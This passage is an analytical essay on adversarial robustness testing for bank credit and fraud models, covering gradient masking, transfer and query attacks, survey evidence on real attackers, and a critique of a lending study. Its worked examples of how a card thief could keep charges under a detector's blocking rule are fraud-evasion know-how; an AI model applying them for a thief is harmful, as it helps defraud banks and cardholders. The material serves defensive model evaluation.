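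Thermometer encoding was the defence most like something a lender might build. It replaces a pixel's brightness with a row of yes-or-no answers (is it above 10%, above 20%, and so on), much as a lender might sort incomes into bands. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack its developers had used. Adversarial images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced this to 67%, and a white-box attack that replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth approximation reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had weakened the network while improving its result on the developers' test.

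### Masking in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers now know about masking, and good papers check for it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a new defence, reports robust accuracy for attacks of 1 to 200 steps and for a wide range of budgets. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) studies models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples, and compares PGD with an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. PGD was stronger for nearly all of them, as it should be, but one type showed masking even though nobody had designed it to hide its gradients.

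Some new defences still mask gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classification, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes. Under a 400-step PGD attack with a very large budget, all but one model failed, and the study attributes the exception to gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes the problem as still evolving. It cites a popular form of adversarial training that masks gradients under some settings, and defences based on image generators for which the usual attack code computes the gradient incorrectly. The review found no single procedure that handles both deterministic and random models, let alone more complex systems. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same mistake in privacy research, where developers built defences that changed the gradients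 an attack relies on but kept testing them with the unchanged attack.

According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), public leaderboards excluded models with random or non-differentiable parts because these were too hard to evaluate. That made the rankings more reliable, but a bank that followed the same rule would have to stop using tree ensembles, which are non-differentiable.

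### Warning signs

Carlini and colleagues list several checks that can expose masking. Each compares a test result with a condition that any properly working attack must meet.

A query or transfer attack should not beat the gradient attack, because a white-box attacker could have run it too. Averages can hide cases where it does. Suppose PGD, a gradient attack, fools a model on 30 applications, and Square Attack, a query attack, fools it on 20. PGD looks stronger, as expected, but if it failed on 15 of those 20, the model can be fooled on at least 45 applications. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the attacks record by record.

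Adding steps to an attack should raise its success rate at first, because the attack can adjust its direction after each step. Equal success rates for a 100-step attack and a one-step attack therefore suggest that the longer attack is stuck. The exception is a nearly linear model, like the credit score in the earlier examples, where one step already finds the worst case.

An attack with a very large budget should succeed on every record, because it can turn any refused application into a copy of an approved one. PGD would still score 0% on the one-split tree with a budget of a million, which shows that the fault is in the attack. In lending, this check works only if the attack can change every field. If it can change only stated income, an applicant with a terrible credit history might be refused at any income, and a success rate below 100% would not mean the attack is faulty.

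An attack's success rate should never fall as its budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that it did fall for one of its ballot-reading networks. A model's performance also should not rise under attack, because the unchanged record is always within the budget and an attacker who finds nothing better can submit it. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) reports that a peer-to-peer lending model's ROC AUC rose from 0.901 to 0.980 under attack.

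None of these signs is conclusive, and Carlini and colleagues warn that even a useless defence could pass every check on their list. Query attacks also have limits. Many of them fail against randomised models, and those that need scores fail against a model that returns only decisions. The second limit is a reason to also include HopSkipJump, which needs only decisions.

### What white-box testing can still claim

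Supporters of white-box testing accept these results but attribute them to weak tests. Their proof concerns the best attack possible with full knowledge of the model, and a PGD run that never leaves its starting point falls short of that. The results for both thermometer encoding and the main example of Tramèr and colleagues support this view, because the transfer attack did better than a poor white-box attack but worse than a good one.

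Networks with real robustness also tend to resist black-box attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested such attacks on image models. The attack that worked best against an ordinary network fooled it on 99.95% of images, but fooled a robust network of the same design on only 2.54%.

This reply preserves the principle but considerably limits what any particular test can show. A validation report usually records that the model withstood a named attack at certain settings. On the supporters' own account, that result is not a ceiling until someone has checked that model for masking and adapted the attack to it. Carlini and colleagues say that even the best existing attacks are not enough at their default settings. The reply also risks making the claim true by definition, because no result could count against white-box testing if every black-box success only proved that the white-box test was incomplete.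 A lender would then learn what a perfect test implies, but not whether its own test was good enough.

Researchers can attack the defences that others publish, but Carlini and colleagues counted only one re-evaluation for every ten papers proposing defences. If a bank keeps its model private, no outsider will test it unless the bank pays for an evaluation or a fraudster attacks the model.

Masking can only make a model look stronger than it is. When PGD finds an altered application that the network approves, the attack has succeeded, however poor the gradients were. The lender in the opening example can therefore rely on the 30 approvals its team found, but not on the 970 refusals.

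## The case that white-box tests describe the wrong attacker in finance

Holders of the first two positions disagree about whether a test like the lender's finds the worst case. Holders of a third doubt that this worst case matters much to a bank. Even a flawless white-box test would describe a different attacker from the fraudster in the opening example, who has no access to the model's weights or gradients and no reason to keep a false application close to an honest one.

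### How people attack real systems

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) began with a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they said they had found no incident that involved gradients.

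Other collections of incidents are also thin. Grosse's *When Your AI Becomes a Target* combined old and new reports but had only 32 AI security incidents, many of which resulted from lapses in ordinary security. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that academics staged some of the supposedly real attacks, and that it isn't clear who else would want to carry them out.

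Apruzzese and colleagues then examined the logs of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector's results were uncertain for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions. Phishers had used simple tricks, such as restyling the company's name on 25 pages, blurring the logo on 23 and cropping the logo on 20.

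This sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A good gradient attack produces a confident wrong answer, so a page built that way would probably not have been among the 9,174. The researchers concede that they can't rule out gradient attacks even for the pages they did see.

Their description of Facebook's spam defences suggests why attackers might not bother with gradients. A post has to pass four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual activity. Only the fourth examines the content, and the deep networks that researchers usually attack are most useful there. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer blocked the post, and the first layer stops the rapid queries that many black-box attacks need. Eykholt and Ahmed (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, similarly complain that academics assume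 attackers can get past every defence outside the model.

The third case is a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair had planned to copy the models, but that takes many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. They finished on day 42. The person who came third worked alone and used almost twice as many queries, but finished on day 12. Query counts leave out this labour, which can be a greater burden on the attacker than the queries.

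Apruzzese and colleagues argue that criminals attack only when they expect the benefit to exceed the cost, so a threat model should include both. Few researchers do this. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the top four security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 27% didn't mention economics, and only three expressed cost in money. 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used images, so this research is a poor guide for a bank that uses boosted trees.

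*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, takes the same view. It considers blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model, the most practical attacks, and it considers most defences against gradient attacks not worthwhile in that field.

### Attackers who ignore the budget

Academic tests usually give the attacker a random record from a dataset and allow small changes to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found these rules in more than fifty papers (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018). They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes too small for anyone to notice, and found no convincing example.

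One proposal is to sort attackers by what they must preserve. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the email from scratch. A card thief is more like the spammer, since the payment has to bring in money but there is no original payment it must resemble.

Their one example from banking is a cheque altered so that a neural network reads a larger amount. A teller who compares the cheque with the transaction will notice the difference, and the bank will reverse the payment. An attacker may prefer a traditional forgery, which can also fool the teller.

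Gilmer and colleagues also tested the digit-reading network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. When they left each digit alone but changed the background pixels without limit, robust accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the model, and typically found an error after about six queries. The network's white-box result was sound within the 0.3 limit, but the network had no protection against attackers who exceeded it.

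One crude attack is to submit unmodified inputs and hope that the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack more successful because they increase the model's error rate on such inputs.

### What practitioners report

Survey evidence supports the claim that outsiders rarely have white-box access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both access the model itself and submit inputs to it, while 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs but not see the model.

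The survey also suggests that black-box attacks often need more queries than an attacker could make. Of 11 such attacks it compares with practice, eight need between 100 and 1,000 queries. More than a third of respondents allowed no queries, and 16% allowed fewer than 100. But about 29% allowed at least 100, and over half of these set no limit. Only about 13 respondents worked in finance and insurance, so these figures may not describe banks well.

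The newest evidence from finance is much thinner. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, interviewed six security specialists from banks and consultancies and surveyed 14 people, eight of them in finance. The study covered AI that helps security teams gather information about attackers. It did not cover fraud models. Five of the 14 said they had encountered attacks on AI such as evasion or tampering with training data. (The paper's abstract gives a percentage that corresponds to four, but only five fits the other answers.) This is more than the incident databases would suggest, but a survey of 14 volunteers is weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

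Low concern among practitioners is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Karaosman and colleagues found little monitoring or robustness testing of the AI models themselves, and a bank that doesn't look for evasion won't report much of it. Concern also seems to depend on professional background. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and found that those with a security background worried more about attacks on models. They found no such link for a background in machine learning.

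### What a card fraudster cannot see

Lunghi and colleagues give reasons specific to fraud detection to doubt that attackers can do what a white-box tester does. The aggregated features described earlier depend on a card's history, which the thief may not know. Other features describe the shop, such as the average number of recent frauds at its payment terminal, which the thief can neither see nor control. Even with a copy of the detector's weights, the thief would have to guess some of its inputs.

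Feedback is also unreliable. If a payment goes through today and an investigator blocks the card tomorrow, the thief doesn't know whether the payment was a success, or which of several payments gave the card away. Two cards can also get different answers for the same purchase because their histories differ. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a thief with few cards, delayed answers and limits on payment frequency has to work slowly, whereas researchers often assume that attacks are too fast for retraining to matter.

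How much these obstacles matter depends on the thief's resources. A thief with an unlimited supply of cards could use each card once and learn about the detector before it changed. Lunghi and colleagues do not determine how many cards would make the threat realistic.

A fraudulent payment also doesn't have to resemble the one it replaces. Investigators mainly see payments that the detector has flagged, so they may never see one with a low score. Lunghi and colleagues cite a study of insurance fraud that requires altered records to escape investigators' notice, but a record can look innocent without being close to the original. For example, a payment of 40 at a supermarket looks ordinary but is very different from a payment of 900 for a television.

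### Overstated and understated danger

On this view, white-box tests may overstate the danger to a detector by giving the attacker knowledge that no outsider has, and also understate the danger to the same detector by allowing only tiny changes.

Suppose a detector blocks any payment above three times the cardholder's average. A thief has 100 stolen cards. Sixty of them have an average payment of 20 and the other 40 have an average of 100, but the thief doesn't know which are which.

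| Attacker | Charge per card | Payments that pass | Money taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box tester, who knows the rule and the averages | 60 or 300, depending on the card | 100 | 15,600 |
| Cautious thief | 60 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Greedy thief | 300 | 40 | 12,000 |

The tester reports a success rate of 100%, while the greedy thief manages 40%. The gap in money is much smaller, because the thief loses mainly the cards that were worth least. The cautious thief matches the tester's success rate but takes less than half the money. So the size of the overstatement depends on what the bank measures. (Both thieves also guessed well. Charging 301 to every card would have brought in nothing.)

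Suppose the bank tests the detector with a small perturbation budget. The tester starts from a blocked payment of 900 on a card with an average of 100, and may change the amount by up to 25. The detector still blocks the payment at 875, so it counts as robust on this record. A thief with three such cards can charge 300 to each and take the same 900.

Overstating the danger can cost a bank money too. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank which overestimates the threat may give up accuracy for robustness it doesn't need. Suppose adversarial training lowers a detector's recall on ordinary fraud from 75% to 70%, but raises its recall on evasion attacks from 0% to 50%. If a share q of frauds are evasion attacks, the training catches more fraud overall only when

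0.50q > 0.05(1 − q)

which means that q must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. If nearly all thieves just use the card and hope, the training lets more fraud through.

The tester has to assume a less informed attacker to avoid overstating the danger, and allow larger changes to avoid understating it. Allowing larger changes doesn't require giving up gradients. A black-box test with the same tiny limit on changes would also miss the thief with three cards. The complaint that white-box tests understate the danger is therefore about the limit, and supporters of white-box testing can accept it, since their proof covers only the changes that the test permits.

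### The reply

The first complaint is harder for supporters of white-box tests to answer, but they can point out that the 4.1% in the survey by Grosse and colleagues covers only third parties. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle because secrecy may not last, and an insider who leaks the weights may also know the hidden features and the cardholders' histories. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say that nobody can rule out powerful future attackers.

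Attackers may also be able to buy the capabilities they now lack. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that building a tool to produce varied attacks costs more than the optimisation. A criminal who had built such a tool could sell it to people without the skills to make their own. Attackers may also need less skill than before, since a consultant told Karaosman and colleagues that they already use AI to improve their attacks. There is plenty of money to pay for such tools. Lunghi and colleagues cite an estimate that global losses from payment fraud rose from $9.84 billion in 2011 to $32.39 billion in 2020.

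An attacker may not need gradients to find the weak spots that a gradient test finds. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that someone without gradients could run much the same search with random changes, as Square Attack does. This would take more attempts, and the consequences of making them in a live payment system are a separate question. But the fact that criminals don't use gradients doesn't show that a gradient test is irrelevant.

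Finally, white-box testing is cheap and quick for a bank, whose testers don't have to buy stolen cards or wait for investigators. This is a good reason to run the test but a weaker reason to act on a bad result, because adversarial training may reduce the model's accuracy in everyday use, even if no capable attacker ever appears.

Card issuers could collect better evidence on this dispute than the phishing logs provide. Customers dispute payments they didn't make, so an issuer eventually learns about many of the frauds its detector passed, including those it passed confidently. If these are mostly unaltered thefts and crude guesses, and issuers whose detectors have better white-box results don't lose less money to fraud, the critics are right about today's attackers. Many frauds just below the blocking limit on cards with very different averages would support the other side, since an outsider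 could hardly guess so well. So would the discovery of stolen model weights or ready-made evasion tools on criminal markets.

A bank could also hire testers and give them only what a thief has, such as a fixed number of cards and delayed answers. If they took nearly as much money as the in-house white-box team, the white-box test would be a fair guide to how that detector performs against thieves. If they took far less, the bank could estimate how much money it saves by keeping the model secret, though those savings would last only until somebody leaked it.

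## Do defences against gradient attacks also stop transfer and query attacks?

Adversarial training can reduce a fraud or credit model's accuracy on ordinary data. That loss is easier to justify if the training also stops attackers who never see the model's gradients. A short algebraic argument gives good reason to expect this for smooth models.

### One gradient, several attackers

Suppose an attacker changes a record x by a small amount δ, whose Euclidean length is at most ε. Let ∇ℓ be the gradient of the target's loss at x, and ∇ℓ̂ the gradient of the substitute's loss at x. Demontis and colleagues derive the effect of a transfer attack in three steps.

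1. For a small change, the target's loss rises by about δ · ∇ℓ.
2. The attacker cannot see ∇ℓ, so they choose the change that raises the substitute's loss most. This change points along the substitute's gradient and uses the whole budget: δ = ε ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖.
3. Putting this δ into the first step gives

Δℓ ≈ ε (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = ε ‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, so θ is zero and the loss rises by ε‖∇ℓ‖. No other change of the same length can do better to first order, including one that a query attack finds by trial and error.

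A defence that makes the target's gradient smaller therefore weakens every attacker who is limited to small changes. One that only turns the gradient away from those of likely substitute models weakens transfer attacks but does nothing against an attacker who learns the right direction from the target's outputs.

The linear credit score from earlier, with weights 2, −1.5, 1 and −0.5, illustrates the first kind of defence. Its gradient has length 2.74, so a white-box attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 can lower the score by 0.274. The substitute with the wrong sign on the fourth weight has a cosine of 0.93 with the target, so the transfer attacker can lower the score by 0.256. Either attack moves an applicant who is 0.2 above the cut-off to below it, and the applicant gets the loan. If retraining halves all the weights but leaves this applicant 0.2 above the cut-off, the reductions fall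 to 0.137 and 0.128, and both attacks fail.

If retraining had also halved the applicant's score, to 0.1, both attacks would succeed again. Gradient size matters only in relation to the distance from the cut-off. Demontis and colleagues similarly warn against comparing gradient sizes across different types of model, but the comparison is informative within one type. They trained pairs of models of the same type to tell handwritten eights from nines, penalising complexity more strongly in one model of each pair. For every type they could attack with gradients, the simpler model had smaller gradients and was harder to fool.

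The formula holds only to first order, so transfer also depends on a third factor, the unevenness of the substitute's loss surface. If that surface is very uneven, its best attack point may reflect chance features of the substitute's training data, and an attack built there may not transfer even when the gradients agree at the starting record.

### What AutoAttack measures

Most of the evidence on defended models is about images and uses AutoAttack as the white-box test. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack's gradient attacks to avoid two common failures of PGD, one of which is a badly chosen step size. Their version starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

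The other failure is the zero gradient of a very confident network, described earlier. To avoid it, Croce and Hein added a loss that divides the difference between the outputs for the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class by the difference between the highest and third-highest outputs. Multiplying all the outputs by the same number above one makes a network more confident without changing its decisions, but it doesn't change this ratio. The ratio needs at least three classes, though, and the form that AutoAttack uses needs four. A bank would need a different loss to test a two-class fraud model, so it can't run the published suite unchanged.

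AutoAttack includes a query attack, Square Attack, run with 5,000 queries, so its success rate is at least as high as that of this component. When a paper reports that AutoAttack succeeded more often than Square Attack, only the size of the gap is informative.

### Black-box attacks on defended image models

*RobustBlack* measured this gap on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. The first experiment compared an ordinary network, ResNet50, with an adversarially trained copy. It used nine transfer attacks and four query attacks, and two of the query attacks also use substitute models.

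One of these two, BASES, builds each attack on a weighted mixture of ten substitutes and adjusts the weights according to the target's answers. It fooled the ordinary network on 81.08% of images and the defended one on 2.83%. The other, TREMBA, uses substitutes to learn a compact space of promising changes and then searches that space with queries. Its success rate fell from 89.56% to 3.56%. (The 99.95% mentioned earlier belongs to a transfer attack called ADMIX, for which the paper also gives a rate of 77.90%.)

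Square Attack did best against the defended network, with 16.05%. AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84%.

The second experiment used nine defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their resistance to AutoAttack. The table shows attack success rates for five of them. MI-FGSM is a pure transfer attack. It follows the gradient of a substitute model and carries some of each step's direction into the next.

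| Defended model | Rank | AutoAttack | Square Attack | BASES | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 21 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 2.36% | 1.28% |
| ResNet50 | 18 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 2.83% | 1.68% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 17 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 2.35% | 1.34% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7 | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.38% | 0.63% |
| Swin-L | 1 | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.26% | 0.56% |

AutoAttack succeeds about half as often against the top-ranked model in this group as against the bottom-ranked one, and the black-box success rates fall by about the same proportion or slightly more. The formula predicts this if adversarial training shrinks the gradient. But a slightly higher rank doesn't reliably mean better resistance to black-box attacks. ResNet50 resists AutoAttack better than ResNet18 does, yet BASES and MI-FGSM both succeed slightly more often against ResNet50.

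All this resistance depends on how much the attacker can change the input. When the limit on the change to each pixel rose from 4/255 to 16/255, TREMBA's success rate against the defended ResNet50 rose from 3.56% to 32.67%. A defence that stops small changes by every kind of attacker may still fail when any of them can make larger changes.

### Two exceptions that depend on the substitute

The model ranked second on RobustBench is an ensemble that mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. AutoAttack fooled it on 25.48% of images, the lowest rate of the nine models. But MI-FGSM fooled it on 2.03%, a higher rate than against ResNet18, the model AutoAttack fooled most often. BASES fooled it on 4.77%, about twice its rate against ResNet18. *RobustBlack* suggests that the ordinary network inside the ensemble explains this, because the substitutes were also ordinary networks. In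 terms of the formula, the ensemble's gradient lines up better with theirs.

These rates are low, and a bank might reasonably not care whether an attack works 2% or 5% of the time. In the second, larger exception, BASES's success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when the attacker replaced the ordinary substitutes with adversarially trained ones. That is almost half of AutoAttack's rate and higher than Square Attack's.

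One of the new substitutes was a smaller version of Swin-L from the same developers, which may have helped the attack on Swin-L, but BASES's success rate also rose from 2.36% to 11.95% against ResNet18, which came from a different group and has a different design. Measurements on 1,000 images support the gradient-alignment explanation, since the gradients of robust targets had higher cosine similarity with those of robust substitutes than with those of ordinary ones, even across designs. With robust substitutes, the ensemble was also no longer unusually vulnerable, as MI-FGSM fooled it on 7.59% of images, compared with 8.94% for Swin-L.

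The transfer attack LGV serves as an unplanned control because it retrains its substitute at a high learning rate before attacking, which completely destroyed the substitute's robustness. Starting with a robust model raised LGV's success rate against Swin-L only from 1.10% to 1.57%.

If a bank tests its defended model only with attacks built on undefended substitutes, it may get a success rate ten times too low. An attacker can do better without the bank's weights by applying the same defence to the substitute. However, defended substitutes did much worse than undefended ones against an ordinary network (BASES fell from 81.08% to 17.94%), so an outsider would have to guess whether the bank's model is defended or try both kinds of substitute.

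The nine models were also a favourable sample, because they had already withstood AutoAttack and *RobustBlack* did not study defences that hide gradients or add randomness. Its results support the claim that real white-box robustness carries over to black-box attacks on images, but they do not show that every model that passes a gradient test will also resist black-box attacks.

### When transfer and query resistance pull apart

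In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) found that changing ordinary training settings, without altering the training data, could improve resistance to one kind of black-box attack while reducing resistance to the other. Their main tests used ResNet-18 on small photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The transfer attacker had ten substitute models, and the query attacker ran Square Attack with 500 queries.

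The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had the clearest effect. These are the results for a single network:

| Learning rate | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

The proposed explanation is smoothness, meaning how slowly a model's gradient changes as the input changes. Attackers tend to use smooth substitutes. Training the target with a low learning rate makes it less smooth, so its gradient matches the substitute's less closely and transferred attacks succeed less often. But a less smooth model also tends to have misclassified inputs closer to each image, and a query attack can find them without a substitute.

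The network in the top row would look fairly safe in a test that used only transfer attacks. A white-box attacker could also run Square Attack, so the network's white-box robust accuracy is at most 13%.

Zimmer and Karame also varied three other settings in groups of networks whose outputs are averaged: weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero; momentum, which makes each training step continue part of the last one; and batch size, the number of examples per step. At the default settings, robust accuracy against transfer attacks was about 0% when every network in a group learned from all the data and 42% when each learned from a separate part.

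| Change in setting | Best transfer result, all data | Best transfer result, separate data | Effect on resistance to Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 50% | 67% | Falls, from 36% to 24% with all data |
| Lower weight decay | 27% | 65% | Varies between 36% and 42% with all data, and 32% and 46% with separate data |
| Larger batches | 26% | 64% | Falls with separate data, steady with all data |
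| Lower momentum | 4% | 51% | Hardly changes |

Across all configurations, lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28 points. On ImageNet, the trade-off between the two was weaker, but the loss of ordinary accuracy was greater. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but reduced it against Square Attack from 34% to 12% and cut ordinary accuracy from 69% to 47%.

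Resistance to transfer attacks and resistance to query attacks can conflict, but adversarial training improved both. The best single network from a search over 100 combinations of settings kept 51% accuracy under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks. Adversarial training reached about 69% and 68%, with only one percentage point less accuracy on unaltered images. It requires much more computation, which is why Zimmer and Karame looked for an alternative.

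A bank shouldn't copy the settings themselves. XGBoost, for example, also has a "learning rate", but it scales the contribution of each new tree, and these experiments don't show what changing it would do.

### The peer-to-peer lending study

Niewzwaag and colleagues' study of peer-to-peer lending is the most detailed test of cross-attack defences on credit data. They used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and three types of model: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer adapted to tables. They trained each type on unaltered data, on data that included each of four attacks separately, and on data that included a mixture of all four. In the attacked versions, they altered a fifth of the records. They then tested every model on unaltered records and under each attack, which gave 90 combinations.

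The first two attacks were PGD and FGSM. FGSM takes a single gradient step of the full budget. The third, DeepFool, has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, sets randomly chosen fields to their lowest or highest value.

The attacks could alter only fields that the researchers considered changeable: income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balance, share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and postcode. This is more realistic than altering every field, but it still gives the attacker more freedom than a real applicant would have. A lender normally gets card balances from a credit bureau, so an applicant could lower them by paying off debt but not by lying. The budget of 0.1 also allows each field to change by up to a tenth of its whole range. If incomes in the data ran from 0 to 250,000, an applicant could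 add 25,000.

The table below shows the transformer's ROC AUC scores. It omits PGD as a test attack because PGD gave nearly the same scores as FGSM.

| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
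| Noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that training on gradient attacks protects well against other gradient attacks but hardly at all against noise, and they recommend training on a mixture of the two. I don't think their table shows that gradient defences fail to carry over to attackers without gradients, although it appears to at first.

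### Why 0.980 is too good

A score that rises under attack is one of the warning signs described earlier. In this case, the attack was meant to disguise defaulters but made them easier to identify.

For each trained model, the share of good borrowers it recognised is identical with no attack and under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. The gradient attacks evidently altered only the defaulters' records, so the model could identify a defaulter from any trace of alteration. Suppose a few huge incomes stretch the range so that nearly all scaled incomes lie below 0.1. FGSM adds 0.1 to the income of every defaulter it attacks, so the model only has to learn that incomes just above 0.1 mean default.

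Niewzwaag and colleagues partly accept this. They write that FGSM and PGD shift the data by a fixed amount, which the trained model learns to recognise. They regard the improvement under DeepFool as a real gain in robustness, but the mixture's score of 0.917 under DeepFool is also higher than its score without an attack.

Recognition of this kind would be useless against a defaulter who knew about it, because the best strategy would be to submit unaltered records. The FGSM-trained transformer caught 94.4% of defaulters who used FGSM, but only 68.4% of those who left their records unaltered.

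After training on FGSM, the logistic regression caught 71.0% of unaltered defaulters and 86.8% of those altered by FGSM. The share caught cannot rise if the attack follows that model's own gradient towards approval, because such a step always lowers a linear model's risk score. Either the code has an error or the altered records came from the gradient of another model, most likely the undefended one. In the second case, 0.980 is a transfer result against a model trained on attacks from the same source, and the study never measured the defended models' white-box robustness.

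In a repeat of the experiment on loans from Prosper, another lending platform, the neural network trained on FGSM again scored far higher under FGSM (0.811) than without an attack (0.705). The transformer's scores were much closer, at 0.712 under FGSM and 0.699 without an attack. The artefact therefore appears in more than one dataset, though its size depends on the model.

### Noise is not a query attack

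The last column of the table measures robustness to random noise, not to a black-box attack, although salt-and-pepper noise also needs no gradients. The noise altered good borrowers' records as well as defaulters', and it made the undefended transformer predict more defaults (18,737, up from 17,383), which is the opposite of what an attacker seeking a loan would want.

Like a noise test, a query attack makes random changes, but it keeps only those that help. Suppose a random change has a 10% chance of getting a refused application approved. A noise test tries once, so it measures a 10% success rate. An attacker with 20 independent tries would succeed 88% of the time, even without using information from the failed tries. Square Attack does use that information, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it was competitive with PGD restarted many times on some robust image networks.

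FGSM training barely changed the transformer's score under noise, which was 0.858 with the training and 0.864 without it. Unsurprisingly, this shows that the training doesn't repair corrupted data. The study did not test whether it would slow down an attacker who submits applications and observes the responses.

### From images to loan applications

The formula applies to a neural network or logistic regression whatever its inputs mean, so shrinking the gradient should also help a credit model resist small changes by any attacker. It can't help a tree ensemble, whose gradient is already zero. The formula is also less reliable for the changes that borrowers make, because it is a first-order approximation and gets worse as the change grows. Demontis and colleagues note that simpler models with few inputs take more visible changes to fool than models with very many inputs, which tiny changes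 can fool.

The success rates carry over much less well, mainly because the number of inputs differs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. A random direction in that many dimensions has a typical cosine of about 0.003 with the target's gradient, so an attacker who doesn't know the gradient is almost helpless. With four changeable fields, the typical cosine is 0.5. A borrower can also do better than random, because everyone knows that lenders prefer higher incomes and lower debts. In the linear example, a substitute with one of four signs wrong still had a cosine of 0.93.

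Not knowing the model should therefore hinder an attacker much less in lending than in image recognition. If white-box attacks on a bank's model succeed 44% of the time, the bank should not expect query attacks to succeed only 16% of the time, as they did on the defended ResNet50. The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, which tests defences on fraud and credit data, is a better guide to the gap between the two rates. Better still, the bank can attack its own defended model, both with queries and with adversarial examples built on substitute models given the same defence.

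## Do gradient attacks find the worst case on tabular financial models?

A bank that attacks its own model can use any method, so it has to decide which ones it needs. Gradients are a natural starting point for a neural network, but on financial tables, an attack that simply follows the gradient tends to produce records that break the rules real ones obey. The most common type of model in banks also has no useful gradient to follow.

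### Attacks that keep a record valid

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe three attacks that respect such rules. CAPGD is a version of PGD that follows the gradient of a modified loss:

ℓ(x) − Σ penalty(x)

Each rule has a penalty that is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves further from obeying it. For the rule that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts, the penalty is max(0, open − total), so a record with 12 open accounts but only 10 total accounts has a penalty of 2. The attack therefore looks for changes that fool the model without breaking the rules.

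When a rule is an exact formula, CAPGD repairs the record after each step by recalculating the field that the formula determines. If a step lowers the loan in the earlier example from 10,000 to 9,500, the repair sets the instalment to 315.54. CAPGD also starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, and it halves its step size when progress stalls, as AutoAttack does.

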